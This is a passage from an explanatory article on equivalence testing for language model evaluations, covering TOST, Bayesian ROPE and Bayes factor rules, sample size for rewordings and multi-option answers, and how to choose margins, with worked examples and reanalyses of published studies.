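| GPQA (graduate science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
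| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

For the comparison of GPTQ and AWQ, the number of questions needed to certify equivalence rises from 2,730 to about 3,780. The error affects paired and independent counts equally, so the ratios between them stay the same. But contrary to Singh's remark, certifying equivalence now takes more questions than detecting a difference at the same margin. Detecting a true 2-point difference with 80 percent power would take about 3,470.

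The correction also changes one result of the audit. Five of the 16 claims didn't come with the information needed for a calculation. Of the other 11, Singh found that only the one in the paper introducing GPTQ used too few questions, 1,838 when it needed 2,010. Singh called even this uncertain, because the paper didn't report how often results switched. The middle half of the switching rates from similar comparisons gave requirements from 1,364 to 4,328 questions. The corrected formula raises that range to about 1,890 to 6,000, so the GPTQ paper falls short throughout it. The other ten claims would still pass, since by Singh's figures their tests could all detect differences of half the margin or less.

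### Limiting the shifts on individual questions

A pass on the average shift does not rule out large shifts that cancel. A researcher who wants to claim that most questions have stable answers can put an upper limit on the share whose shift is at least as large as the margin:

1. Run TOST on each question separately at the 5 percent level.
2. Count the questions that fail.
3. Compute a 95 percent upper confidence bound for the failure rate in the population of questions.
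4. Divide the bound by 0.95, because a question whose shift is at or beyond the margin can still pass up to 5 percent of the time.

Suppose a researcher collects 800 answers per wording for 200 randomly chosen questions, and 10 questions fail the equivalence test with a 10-point margin. The upper bound on the failure rate is 8.3 percent. Dividing by 0.95 gives 8.8 percent, so the researcher can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 9 percent of questions in the population shift by 10 points or more.

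This method needs many answers per question, since a question that fails the test only through noise still counts against the claim. With 20 answers per wording, a question with an answer probability near 70 percent has almost no chance of passing, so the bound would be close to 100 percent even if no question shifted.

A cheaper method combines the evidence from all the questions before testing. The researcher squares each measured shift, so that positive and negative shifts can't cancel, and subtracts the part of the square that chance would produce. For each question the estimate is

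(p̂₁ − p̂₂)² − p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/(n − 1) − p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/(n − 1).

If a model says yes 14 times out of 20 to one wording and 10 times out of 20 to the other, the observed squared shift is 0.04. About 0.024 of that is expected noise, leaving an estimate of 0.016 for the true squared shift. Some estimates will be negative, and the researcher should keep them, because discarding them would push the average up. Over many samples, the average estimate equals the average true squared shift.

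Wang shows why the subtraction matters, using a similar correction for the variance of the true differences between two models. Without the correction, the estimate was typically off by about 70 percent with five answers per question, even when there were 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't help, because the noise inflates every question's estimate.

The test for squared shifts is one-sided because the true average square can't be negative. The researcher again treats each question as one observation, adds 1.645 standard errors to the average estimate, and checks that the total is below m². The square root of that total is an upper bound on the root-mean-square shift, an average that gives large shifts extra weight. With 200 questions, 20 answers per wording, answer probabilities of 70 percent and no true shifts, the bound would typically be about 6 percentage points.

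The average absolute shift is never larger than the root-mean-square shift, so the same bound applies to it. Under this bound, at most (6/10)², or 36 percent, of questions can shift by 10 points or more. This is a much weaker limit than 9 percent, but the study needs 8,000 answers instead of 320,000.

### Several rewordings at once

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that each of ten rewordings of a question is within 10 points of the original. The researcher runs TOST on each rewording and makes the claim only if all ten pass. Each test can then use the 5 percent level, with no correction for the number of tests.

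The starting hypothesis is that at least one rewording shifts the answer by 10 points or more. If the seventh rewording does, for example, its test passes at most 5 percent of the time. The researcher claims that all ten shifts are under 10 points only if all ten tests pass, so the chance of making that claim falsely is also at most 5 percent.

The statistician Roger Berger proposed a general test of this kind in 1982, now known as an intersection-union test. TOST is an example. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, contrast it with the union-intersection method, where a single rejection is enough, so each test must be stricter than the overall level. The union-intersection case applies to a researcher who tries ten rewordings and reports whichever ones pass. If all ten had shifts exactly at the margin and the tests were independent,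 there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one would pass.

Claiming that all ten rewordings are equivalent to the original requires no correction for multiple tests, but it does require more answers. With an answer probability of 70 percent and a 10-point margin, 455 answers per wording give each test 90 percent power if the true shift is zero. If the ten tests were independent, all of them would pass only 35 percent of the time. The real figure is somewhat higher because the tests share the answers to the original wording. Guaranteeing at least a 90 percent chance that all ten pass requires 99 percent power for each test, which takes about 750 answers per wording. Collecting more answers to the original also helps, since they enter every comparison. For a fixed total, the most efficient split gives the original about √10, or roughly three, times as many answers as each rewording.

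The bigger drop in the chance of passing comes from rewordings that do have some effect, because the overall claim can't pass more often than the rewording least likely to pass. If nine rewordings have no effect and one shifts the answer by 8 points, that one is still within the margin, but with 750 answers per wording it passes only about a fifth of the time. Adding rewordings makes it more likely that the study includes one like this.

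Two rewordings that are each within 10 points of the original may be almost 20 points apart. If the original gets 50 percent yes, one rewording could get 59 and another 41. To claim that all 11 wordings are within 10 points of each other, the researcher has to test all 55 pairs, again at the 5 percent level for each.

An overall test of whether several wordings differ cannot replace equivalence testing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance to extend Miller's paired comparison to more than two models answering the same questions. The same method could compare several wordings, but it starts by assuming that all the averages are equal. A non-significant result therefore does not show that they are equal, just as a non-significant difference test does not show that two wordings are equivalent.

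### Questions with more than two options

For a multiple-choice question, the researcher likewise tests the shift in each option's probability against the margin, and claims equivalence only if every option passes at the 5 percent level.

This also limits how far the answers as a whole can have moved. The total variation distance between two sets of answer probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences:

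TV = ½ Σ |p₁ⱼ − p₂ⱼ|,

where j runs over the options. It equals the largest possible change in the probability of any group of options. If four options each shift by less than 5 points, the sum of the differences is less than 20 points and the distance is less than 10.

The distance can come close to this limit. Suppose the probabilities of A, B, C and D go from 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent to 45, 35, 15 and 5 percent. No option moves by more than 5 points, but the chance that the model picks A or B rises from 70 to 80 percent. If A and B are the two answers in favor of a policy, the researcher may care more about that 10-point shift than about any single option. A 5-point margin per option therefore amounts to a 10-point margin for the whole question. The limit is still 10 points with five options, because the total rise must equal the total fall, and either at most two options rise or at most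 two fall.

Chance inflates any measure based on absolute differences, including this distance, so checking that the distance between the measured proportions is small is not enough. If four options are equally likely under both wordings and the researcher collects 400 answers to each wording, the measured distance averages about 5 points even though the true distance is zero.

Testing each option avoids this problem but takes more answers than testing a yes-or-no question does. With four equally likely options and a 5-point margin, testing one option with 80 percent power takes about 1,290 answers per wording. For an 80 percent chance that all four pass, each test needs 95 percent power, which takes about 1,950 answers per wording.

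The number of answers needed grows quickly with the number of options. With 100 equally likely options, limiting the total distance to 10 points means showing that each option shifts by less than 0.2 points, which would take roughly 110,000 answers per wording.

### Why free-text answers are harder still

A model that replies in free text has an enormous number of possible outputs. There are better methods than testing each output separately, but theory shows that even the best possible test needs a great many samples.

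*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies how many samples it takes to compare two unknown distributions over M possible outcomes. A test of exact equality has to accept if the distributions are identical and reject if they are far apart, but it can do either if they are slightly different. A tolerant test also has to accept if they are slightly different.

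For fixed distances, the number of samples needed to test for exact equality grows in proportion to M^(2/3), where M is the number of possible outcomes. For a tolerant test, where "close" is a fixed fraction of "far", it grows in proportion to M/log M. Ignoring constants, a million possible outcomes would take around 10,000 samples for exact equality and 70,000 for the tolerant test. A billion outcomes would take about 1 million and 50 million.

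An exact-equality test with enough samples can rule out a large distance if it accepts, but like the power approach, it may reject because of a trivial difference. A claim of robustness requires a test that tolerates small differences, which takes more samples.

The difficulty arises because a test that sees most outcomes once or never can't estimate each outcome's probability, so it adds up weak evidence across outcomes. Canonne and colleagues use a statistic based on squared differences in counts, with the expected noise subtracted, much like the corrected squared shift above. If the distributions are identical, this statistic averages zero, so a clearly positive value shows a difference. Once small differences are acceptable, however, its size doesn't reliably show whether the total difference is small enough. Suppose one rewording moves a single percentage point of probability from one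 output to another, while a second moves 10 points in total, spread evenly over 10,000 outputs. The second change is ten times as large in total variation distance, but its sum of squared differences is 50 times smaller. Canonne and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the terms, but their lower bound shows that no method can avoid needing extra samples to allow for small differences.

When one of the two distributions is known exactly, a test for exact equality can also accept small differences without needing more samples. For 10,000 possible outcomes and a "far" distance of 10 percentage points, these differences can be only up to about half a percentage point, ignoring constants.

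Tests for exact equality can work with few samples if they compare the right features of the text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that host open models serve the model the developer released. Their test counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position, and checks whether matches are more common within each batch of replies than between the batches. With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, it detected changes such as compression and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models.

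The result does not show that the other 20 services ran the original model, because the test was much less likely to detect mild compression that halves the precision of the model's numbers. A comparison based on matching tokens can also miss some differences, however many replies it uses.

With replies of up to 50 tokens and a vocabulary of about 128,000, there are too many possible replies for a tolerant test over all of them. The practical solution is to sort the replies into a few categories, such as yes, no and refusal, and run an equivalence test on each. A pass then applies only to the share of replies in each category, so two wordings could pass even if their replies give completely different reasons.

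## Bayesian answers: the region of practical equivalence and the Bayes factor

TOST would seldom pass if the shift were as large as the margin, but a pass does not mean that the shift is probably smaller. Bayesian methods give the probability that it is smaller. They require the researcher to choose a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible shift was before the data came in.

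### The posterior for a shift

The usual prior for an answer probability is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

With a = b = 1, the prior is flat, meaning its density is the same everywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If the model answers yes y times out of n, updating the prior Beta(a, b) gives the posterior Beta(a + y, b + n − y).

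For the road-charge question, with 288 yeses out of 400 to the original and 280 out of 400 to the rewording, the calculation goes like this:

1. Give each answer probability a flat prior, Beta(1, 1).
2. Update both. The original's posterior is Beta(289, 113), with an average of 71.9 percent and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The rewording's is Beta(281, 121), with an average of 69.9 percent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.
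3. Draw one random value from each posterior and subtract the second from the first. Repeat this 100,000 times. The differences approximate the posterior for the shift.
4. Count the share of differences that lie between −m and m.

The posterior for the shift has a mean of 2.0 points and a standard deviation of 3.2 points. About 99 percent of it lies within 10 points of zero and about 81 percent within 5 points. There is about a 17 percent chance that the rewording lowered the yes rate by 5 points or more, and a little over a 1 percent chance that it raised the rate by that much.

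Those two figures are almost the same as the TOST p-values for a 5-point margin, 0.175 and 0.015. With flat priors and hundreds of answers, the posterior probability beyond each edge of the margin nearly equals the one-sided p-value for that edge. Unlike the p-value, the posterior probability is a probability about the shift itself, and it depends on the prior.

### Turning the posterior into a verdict

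Bayesian statisticians call the range from −m to +m the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a decision rule that compares the ROPE with the 95 percent highest density interval (HDI). The HDI contains 95 percent of the posterior, and every value inside it has a higher density than any value outside, which makes it the shortest interval with that much probability. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, quote the 2018 version of the rule, which has three outcomes:

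- If the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, accept that the shift is practically zero.
- If the whole HDI lies outside the ROPE, reject that claim.
- Otherwise, withhold judgement.

The HDI for the road-charge data runs from −4.3 to 8.3 points, so the researcher accepts equivalence with a 10-point margin and withholds judgement with a 5-point margin. TOST led to the same conclusions. To reject equivalence, the researcher needs a larger and more precisely measured shift. For example, if the two wordings got 1,200 and 1,040 yeses out of 1,600 answers each, the HDI would run from 6.8 to 13.1 points, entirely outside a ROPE of ±5 points.

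Liao and colleagues prefer a simpler rule, in which the researcher reports the posterior probability that the shift is inside the ROPE and accepts equivalence if it exceeds 95 percent. They object that the HDI rule gives the verdict "undecided" in very different situations. The verdict is the same whether the HDI lies almost entirely inside the ROPE or about half of it lies outside. This happens in the road-charge data at margins of 5 and 8 points.

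| Margin | Probability inside the ROPE | TOST at 5 percent | Probability above 95 percent | 95 percent HDI inside the ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 81% | Not shown | Undecided | Undecided |
| 8 points | 97% | Equivalent | Equivalent | Undecided |
| 10 points | 99% | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |

With flat priors and many answers, the three rules differ only in strictness. TOST requires less than 5 percent of the posterior to lie beyond each edge of the margin. The probability rule requires less than 5 percent beyond both edges together. Kruschke's rule requires less than about 2.5 percent beyond each edge, so a result that passes it also passes the other two.

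### What the prior does when answers are few

Flat priors on two answer probabilities imply only a 10 percent chance that the shift between them is under 5 points, and an even chance that it is over 29 points. Few people who have measured rewordings would expect shifts that large. With 400 answers per wording the data outweigh this assumption, but with 20 the assumption still affects the result.

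For the model that said yes 14 times out of 20 to one wording and 10 times out of 20 to the other, flat priors put about a quarter of the posterior for the difference within 10 points of zero. The HDI runs from about −10 to +45 points. Both rules leave the researcher undecided.

Now suppose that the researcher has measured many similar rewordings on this model and found shifts of a few points. To reflect this, the researcher might use a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. The prior probability of a shift under 10 points in either direction is then 98.8 percent. The measured shift is 20 points with a standard error of about 15. The posterior has an average of 1.3 points, an HDI from about −6 to 9, and a probability of 98.6 percent inside the ROPE. Under Kruschke's rule, the researcher accepts equivalence, even though the measured shift was twice the margin.

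The calculation is correct, and if the prior is right, so is the conclusion. But the 40 answers added no support for it, since they slightly lowered the probability of equivalence, from 98.8 to 98.6 percent. A reader can see this only if the researcher reports the prior probability next to the posterior.

A prior this narrow stays influential even with a lot of data. If the model had answered yes 280 times out of 400 to one wording and 200 times out of 400 to the other, again a 20-point shift, the same prior would leave about a 26 percent chance that the true shift is under 10 points. With flat priors the chance would be well under 1 percent. Surprising data override priors with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, much sooner, so these priors are safer for a researcher who expects small shifts but wants to find out about large ones.

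Informative priors are still useful. With the normal prior, the probability that the road-charge shift is under 5 points rises from 81 to 93 percent, a gain that would otherwise take many more answers. The risk is that a researcher who hopes to show stability also chooses the prior. Reporting the result under both a flat prior and an informative one lets readers judge how much it depends on the choice.

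### The HDI depends on the scale

Etz, Chávez de la Peña and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to Kruschke's rule in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*. Two researchers with the same data, prior and ROPE can reach different verdicts because one works with probabilities and the other with odds.

Their example is a fictional hamster trained to smell whether cheese is safe to eat. It is right 32 times out of 47. Its owners start with a flat prior and agree that a success rate between 47 and 53 percent counts as guessing, so that range is the region of practical equivalence (ROPE). They express the success rate on three scales and convert the ROPE to each one.

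| Scale | ROPE | 95 percent HDI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.542 to 0.800 | Not guessing |
| Log-odds | −0.12 to 0.12 | Starts just above 0.12 | Not guessing |
| Odds | 0.887 to 1.128 | 1.02 to 3.61 | Undecided |

This happens because density is probability per unit of the scale, and changing the scale stretches some regions more than others. Going from 90 to 95 percent moves the odds from 9 to 19, while going from 95 to 99 percent moves them from 19 to 99. In the more stretched regions, the same probability is spread over a longer interval, so its density falls. The HDI contains the values with the highest density, so switching to the odds scale drops some high values from it and adds some low ones. In the hamster's case, some of the added values fall inside the ROPE.

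A change of scale can turn an acceptance or a rejection into "undecided", or the reverse, but it cannot turn an acceptance into a rejection. Etz and colleagues still consider this dependence on scale a fundamental weakness. They argue that sticking to a single scale does not remove it, because the choice of that scale was arbitrary.

The choice of scale is less arbitrary for answer probabilities than for many quantities in psychology, since a percentage is simply a share of answers. It makes little difference near 50 percent, where converting to log-odds stretches the probability scale almost evenly, but the stretching is severe near 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a model says yes 20 times out of 20, and the researcher will treat any true rate above 85 percent as practically always yes. On the probability scale, the HDI runs from 87 to 100 percent, so the researcher accepts that the model practically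 always says yes. On the log-odds scale, where 100 percent is infinitely far away, the HDI runs from 80 to 99.8 percent when converted back to percentages, so the researcher is undecided.

The same problem affects comparisons of rare answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice 38 times in 10,000 under one wording and 30 times in 10,000 under another, and the researcher has declared that anything from half to double the rate is equivalent. On the scale of the ratio between the two rates, the HDI runs from about 0.73 to 1.95, inside the ROPE. On the scale of the ratio's logarithm, it corresponds to a range from about 0.79 to 2.04, which extends past it. (Switching between a shift in points and a shift in log-odds is a different matter, since those are different measures of change. A ratio and its logarithm are the same measure with different labels.)

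As a quick repair, Etz and colleagues replace the HDI with a quantile interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the posterior. Relabelling the scale keeps the posterior values in order, so the interval still contains the same values. For the hamster, this interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.80 and lies outside the ROPE on all three scales.

Quantile intervals have a drawback, however, when the observed rate is near 0 or 100 percent. After 20 yeses out of 20, the interval runs from about 84 to 99.9 percent. It excludes the highest rates, which fit a perfect record best, and includes lower rates that fit it worse. Because the interval extends below 85 percent, the researcher with the 85 percent threshold is undecided, although the probability that the rate is above 85 percent is 97 percent.

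That probability is the same on every scale, and Etz and colleagues offer it as an even simpler repair. They apply it to a trial of a program to reduce cannabis use among 2,190 Australian high school students. The trial's researchers had defined odds ratios from 0.9 to 1.1 as practically no effect. At 36 months, the HDI ran from 0.12 to 0.99, which overlapped the ROPE, so the researchers called the result ambiguous. But the odds ratio had only a 4 percent probability of being inside the ROPE and a 93 percent probability of being below 0.9. These probabilities are fairly strong evidence that the groups were not equivalent, even though the overlap left the result undecided.

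### The interval Bayes factor

A posterior probability mixes the evidence in the data with the prior. The Bayes factor is an attempt to isolate the evidence. It compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed data. For equivalence, these are

|δ| < m and |δ| ≥ m,

where δ is the true shift. Each hypothesis covers many possible shifts, so the researcher also needs a prior over the shifts within it. The probability of the data under a hypothesis is then an average over those shifts, weighted by the prior. The interval Bayes factor is the first average divided by the second. A value of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the shift is inside the margin, and a value near 1 means that they hardly discriminate.

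The interval Bayes factor differs from the more common point-null Bayes factor, in which one hypothesis is that the shift is exactly zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, points out that a point-null Bayes factor in favor of zero does not by itself show practical equivalence. The two Bayes factors can also conflict in large studies. Suppose a model answers yes 7,000 times out of 10,000 to one wording and 6,800 times out of 10,000 to the other, and the prior for the shift is normal with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The point-null Bayes factor favors a nonzero shift by about seven to one, but the interval Bayes factor with a 5-point margin favors equivalence by several hundred thousand to one.

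The same conflict arose in a project to replicate cancer biology experiments. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) reanalysed 15 of the project's effects that the original studies had reported as null. For three of them, all from one study with 514 cases and its replication with 1,153, the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with effects inside the equivalence range. Rewording a question nearly always changes the answer probability a little, so only the interval version is relevant to whether the answers are practically unchanged.

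Liao and colleagues proved a simple link between the interval Bayes factor and the probability inside the ROPE:

Bayes factor = (posterior odds of being inside the ROPE) / (prior odds of being inside the ROPE).

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. With flat priors, the probability that the road-charge shift is under 5 points is 9.75 percent before the data and 81 percent after. The odds go from 0.108 to 4.32, so the Bayes factor is 40. The link also makes the Bayes factor easy to compute. A researcher can draw values from the posterior with standard software, find the share inside the ROPE, and divide the posterior odds by the prior odds.

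Even with a Bayes factor of 40 in favor of equivalence, there is a 19 percent chance that the shift is 5 points or more, and TOST does not pass. The Bayes factor is large mainly because the flat priors gave a small shift such a low probability before the data were seen. The table shows results for the same data and 5-point margin with normal priors of different widths, all centered on zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Prior probability inside the ROPE | Posterior probability inside the ROPE | Bayes factor for equivalence |
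|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 68% | 90% | 4.1 |
| 10 points | 38% | 84% | 8.4 |
| 20 points | 20% | 82% | 18 |
| 40 points | 10% | 81% | 39 |

As the prior widens, the posterior probability settles at about 81 percent, but the Bayes factor grows without limit. A wide prior spreads the second hypothesis's probability over enormous shifts that the data contradict, which lowers the average probability of the data under that hypothesis. This is Lindley's paradox. Liao and colleagues use it to explain why the ROPE probability seems more robust. A wider prior raises the Bayes factor for equivalence but also lowers the prior probability of equivalence, and the two effects cancel.

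The posterior probability is therefore the steadier number to report when nobody has a well-founded prior for the size of shifts. A researcher who reports a Bayes factor should state the prior's width and show the result for several widths. The Bayes factor is useful for checking whether a high posterior probability comes from the answers or from the prior. For the rewording that went from 14 yeses out of 20 to 10, the narrow prior gave a 98.6 percent posterior probability of equivalence, but the Bayes factor was about 0.9, so the answers provide no evidence for equivalence.

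The Bayes factor also depends on the margin. Liao and colleagues reanalysed 22 trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack, measuring the effect on deaths as a log odds ratio. With a margin of 0.1, the data were 35.6 times as probable under an effect beyond the margin as under one inside it. With a margin of 0.2 the figure was 4.4, and with 0.3 it was 0.41, weakly in favor of equivalence. The prior also widened with the margin, so the change is not due to the margin alone.

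### Which method finds equivalence more often

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared TOST, Kruschke's rule and the interval Bayes factor in *Decisions about equivalence* (2021). They considered two groups of 50, 100, 250 or 500 cases each, with true differences from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations and margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. They used Cauchy priors of three widths for the Bayesian methods. They ran TOST at the 5 percent level, used a 95 percent HDI for Kruschke's rule, and required a Bayes factor of at least 3 or 10. For yes-or-no answers with a probability near 70 percent, their margins correspond to about 5, 9 and 14 percentage points.

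In the smaller samples, TOST and Kruschke's rule never indicated equivalence, whatever the true difference. With margins of 0.2 or 0.3, they generally needed more than 250 cases per group to be useful. The Bayes factor detected equivalence more often, but it also falsely indicated equivalence more often when the true difference was at or beyond the margin. Linde and colleagues still recommended it, particularly for studies that cannot collect many cases.

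Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, objected that the comparison was uneven, because any test detects equivalence more often if it is allowed more false positives. They pointed out that in the original simulation, with a margin of 0.1 and the middle prior, the Bayes factor's false-positive rate was above 60 percent at both thresholds. They repeated the simulation with 25,000 datasets in each of 1,836 scenarios, adjusting the Bayes factor threshold and the HDI percentage until each method declared equivalence exactly 5 percent of the time when the true difference equalled the margin.

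With matched error rates, the Bayesian methods had almost exactly the same power as the most powerful frequentist test, while TOST had less power in small samples. The width of the prior no longer mattered. But matching the error rates meant setting the Bayes factor threshold anywhere from 4 to 196, depending on the scenario, and the HDI percentage anywhere from 34 to 94.

This near-identity arises because, for a given sample size, margin and amount of noise, each method declares equivalence when the measured difference is small enough. The methods differ only in the cut-off, so adjusting one method's threshold moves its cut-off to match another's.

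The table shows the size of these differences for the road-charge question. It assumes 400 answers per wording, a 5-point margin and a standard error of 3.24 points. The Bayes factor uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 40 points, about as wide as flat priors imply.

| Rule | Declares equivalence if the measured shift is under | Passes when the true shift is 0 | Passes when the true shift is 5 points |
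|---|---|---|---|
| TOST at 5 percent | Never | 0% | 0% |
| 95 percent HDI inside the ROPE | Never | 0% | 0% |
| Bayes factor above 3 | 7.2 points | 97% | 75% |
| Bayes factor above 10 | 4.8 points | 86% | 48% |
| Bayes factor above 61 | 0.7 points | 16% | 5% |

With a Bayes factor threshold of 3, the researcher would declare the wordings equivalent to within 5 points even after measuring a shift of 7 points. Raising the threshold to 61 brings the false-equivalence rate down to the 5 percent that TOST allows, but removes most of the extra power.

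A Bayesian can reply that a 5 percent error rate at the edge of the margin is the wrong target. Campbell and Gustafson set out the alternative principle that, if true shifts vary according to the prior, a Bayes factor rule minimises the average loss from mistakes. The right threshold is k(1 − q)/q, where q is the prior probability of equivalence and k is how many times worse a false claim of equivalence is than a missed one. If equivalence has an even chance and a false claim is ten times worse, the threshold is 10. A frequentist instead limits the error rate in the worst case, so each method can be right by its own standard.

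That defence requires a realistic prior, and a standard deviation of 40 points is unrealistic for most rewordings. With a prior standard deviation of 5 points and thousands of answers per wording, requiring a Bayes factor above 10 gives a false-equivalence rate of about 5 percent at the margin, instead of 48 percent. The protection this threshold provides therefore depends heavily on the prior, which many readers would skip over.

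Linde and colleagues replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024) that the matched results have little bearing on practice, because researchers use the usual thresholds without calibrating them, and the methods do behave differently at those thresholds. This is true, but it is also a reason for caution about their recommendation of the Bayes factor, because without calibration its extra power comes with extra false claims.

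Linde and colleagues had counted "undecided" and "not equivalent" as the same outcome. In *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, Göppert, Meyen and Franz reran the simulation with all three outcomes separate. They found that the Bayes factor was more often undecided when the groups truly differed than when they were equivalent, which biases it towards equivalence overall. Making its thresholds symmetric, such as 10 for equivalence and 1/10 against, did not remove the bias. Kruschke's rule and its counterpart with confidence intervals did not have this bias.

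The link between the Bayes factor and the ROPE helps explain the bias. If a very large study with a 5-point margin measures a shift of exactly 5 points, the posterior probability of equivalence is about 50 percent. The wide prior gave equivalence a probability of 10 percent, so the Bayes factor is about 9 in favor of equivalence, where an unbiased measure of evidence might be expected to be neutral.

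Linde and colleagues' case for the Bayes factor is strongest when data are scarce, as with patients who have a rare disease, but language model answers are usually easy to collect. With 4,000 answers per wording and a 5-point margin, TOST, Kruschke's rule and a Bayes factor above 10 all declare equivalence more than 99 percent of the time if the true shift is zero. Their results differ mainly when the true shift is close to the margin. If the true shift is 5 points, the Bayes factor with the wide prior still declares equivalence nearly half the time.

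## Choosing the margin

Every equivalence test needs a margin, and researchers cannot derive it from the data. Schuirmann wrote that the limits for drugs should be set by experts in biopharmaceutics and medicine, "not by the statistician!" *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces the idea to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 suggested testing whether two averages differ by no more than "the smallest difference of practical interest".

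Drug regulators have conventional limits, such as 80 to 125 percent of the original drug's availability in the body. Nobody has set comparable limits for language models' answers. The nearest counterpart to the medical expert is the person who will rely on the answers, who has to say what harm a shift would do.

Psychologists also have to decide how small an effect can be and still matter. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, recommend three ways to do this. Researchers can ask people how much change they notice in themselves, weigh the benefits of acting on an effect against the drawbacks, or seek a consensus among experts. All three could work for rewording. For example, a researcher could show journalists pairs of yes rates, such as 70 and 63 percent, and ask whether they would describe the model's view differently.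 The smallest gap at which most of them would is a justified margin.

### Conventional margins

Researchers often choose a margin, such as 5 percentage points or 0.2 standard deviations, because others have used it. The best argument for this practice is that researchers cannot tailor a customary margin to their data. Results that share a margin are also easy to compare.

The figure of 0.2 standard deviations comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen's benchmark for a small effect. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, report a growing consensus against using Cohen's benchmarks as margins. They think even benchmarks based on a field's typical effects are weak, because the effect size that matters varies with the topic, the variables and the design.

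The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points when p is 50 percent, 6 points at 90 percent and 2 points at 99 percent. A tighter margin for rare answers may be sensible, but here it comes from the formula rather than from a judgement about which differences matter.

In a study of many questions, a margin set in standard deviations of the measured shifts can depend on how much data the researcher collects, because that standard deviation includes sampling noise. In the earlier example of 200 questions whose true shifts had a standard deviation of 10 points, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations of the measured shifts would be about 12 points with one answer per wording and 2.6 points with 50.

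A margin of 5 percentage points avoids that problem, but it is no better justified. If a model gave dangerous advice 4 percent of the time under one wording and never under another, the difference would fall within the margin. Conventions may also discourage people from justifying their choice of margin. Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a review of 122 equivalence studies in psychology, of which only 23 justified their margin. Another 51 described it clearly without justifying it, and the rest described it vaguely or not at all.

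In a plain-language article about their method, Koobs and Koning argue that if an application has no natural margin, "no expert or convention can make one appear". This is a good objection to borrowing a margin from another field, but it is weaker when the researcher can say what the answers will be used for.

### Noise between identical prompts

A shift in the yes rate may matter even if it is no larger than the variation between identical prompts. If a researcher asks the original question in two batches and the yes rates differ by 8 points, that difference alone does not justify accepting any rewording whose yes rate is within 8 points of the original's.

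But two batches with the same wording have the same answer probability, so the true shift between them is zero and the 8 points are sampling noise. The size of that noise depends on how many answers the researcher collected. With an answer probability of 70 percent, two batches with the same wording differ by up to about 28 points in 95 percent of cases if each has 20 answers, and by up to about 2.8 points if each has 2,000. A margin based on this noise would be ten times as wide in the smaller study, so a researcher could make the test easier to pass by collecting less data. Accepting every rewording inside the noise range also amounts to running a difference test and treating a non-significant result as evidence that the answers are the same.

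Noise belongs in the calculation of sample size. The researcher chooses the margin, then collects enough answers to make the noise small beside it.

A better argument for tolerating shifts smaller than the noise is that a person who asks a question once would never notice them. The road-charge rewording moved the yes rate from 70 to 62 percent but added less than one percentage point to a disagreement rate of about 45 percent. However, this argument applies only to a single user, and a company whose chatbot answers that question a million times would get 80,000 fewer yeses.

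If the probability of an answer itself changes between runs, that variation sets a lower limit on useful margins. For example, if changes to a provider's servers move the yes rate by 2 points from day to day, a margin of 1 point makes little sense, because the yes rate for a single wording already varies by more than that.

### Comparison with a real change of content

A researcher could instead compare the effect of rewording a question with the effect of changing what it asks. If changing the content moves the answers by 50 points and rewording moves them by 2, the model responds mostly to content. The margin might be a tenth of the content effect, which is 5 points in this example.

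Yang and colleagues made the reverse comparison, using rewordings to judge the effects of targeted edits. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis, and made two altered versions of each. One swapped all the gendered words, and the other paraphrased a single sentence, changing about the same share of the tokens as the swap. They counted how often each edit changed the answers of two models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

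| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

Without the paraphrases, a reader would probably have taken 14.9 percent as a sign of gender bias. Yang and colleagues describe the difference between the two rates for the smaller model as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but caution that this does not show there is no effect. An equivalence test can give a more definite answer. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference, so the 90 percent interval runs from roughly −1.4 to 3.0 points. The gender swap may therefore change answers up to about 3 points more often than a paraphrase does, or up to about 1.4 points less often.

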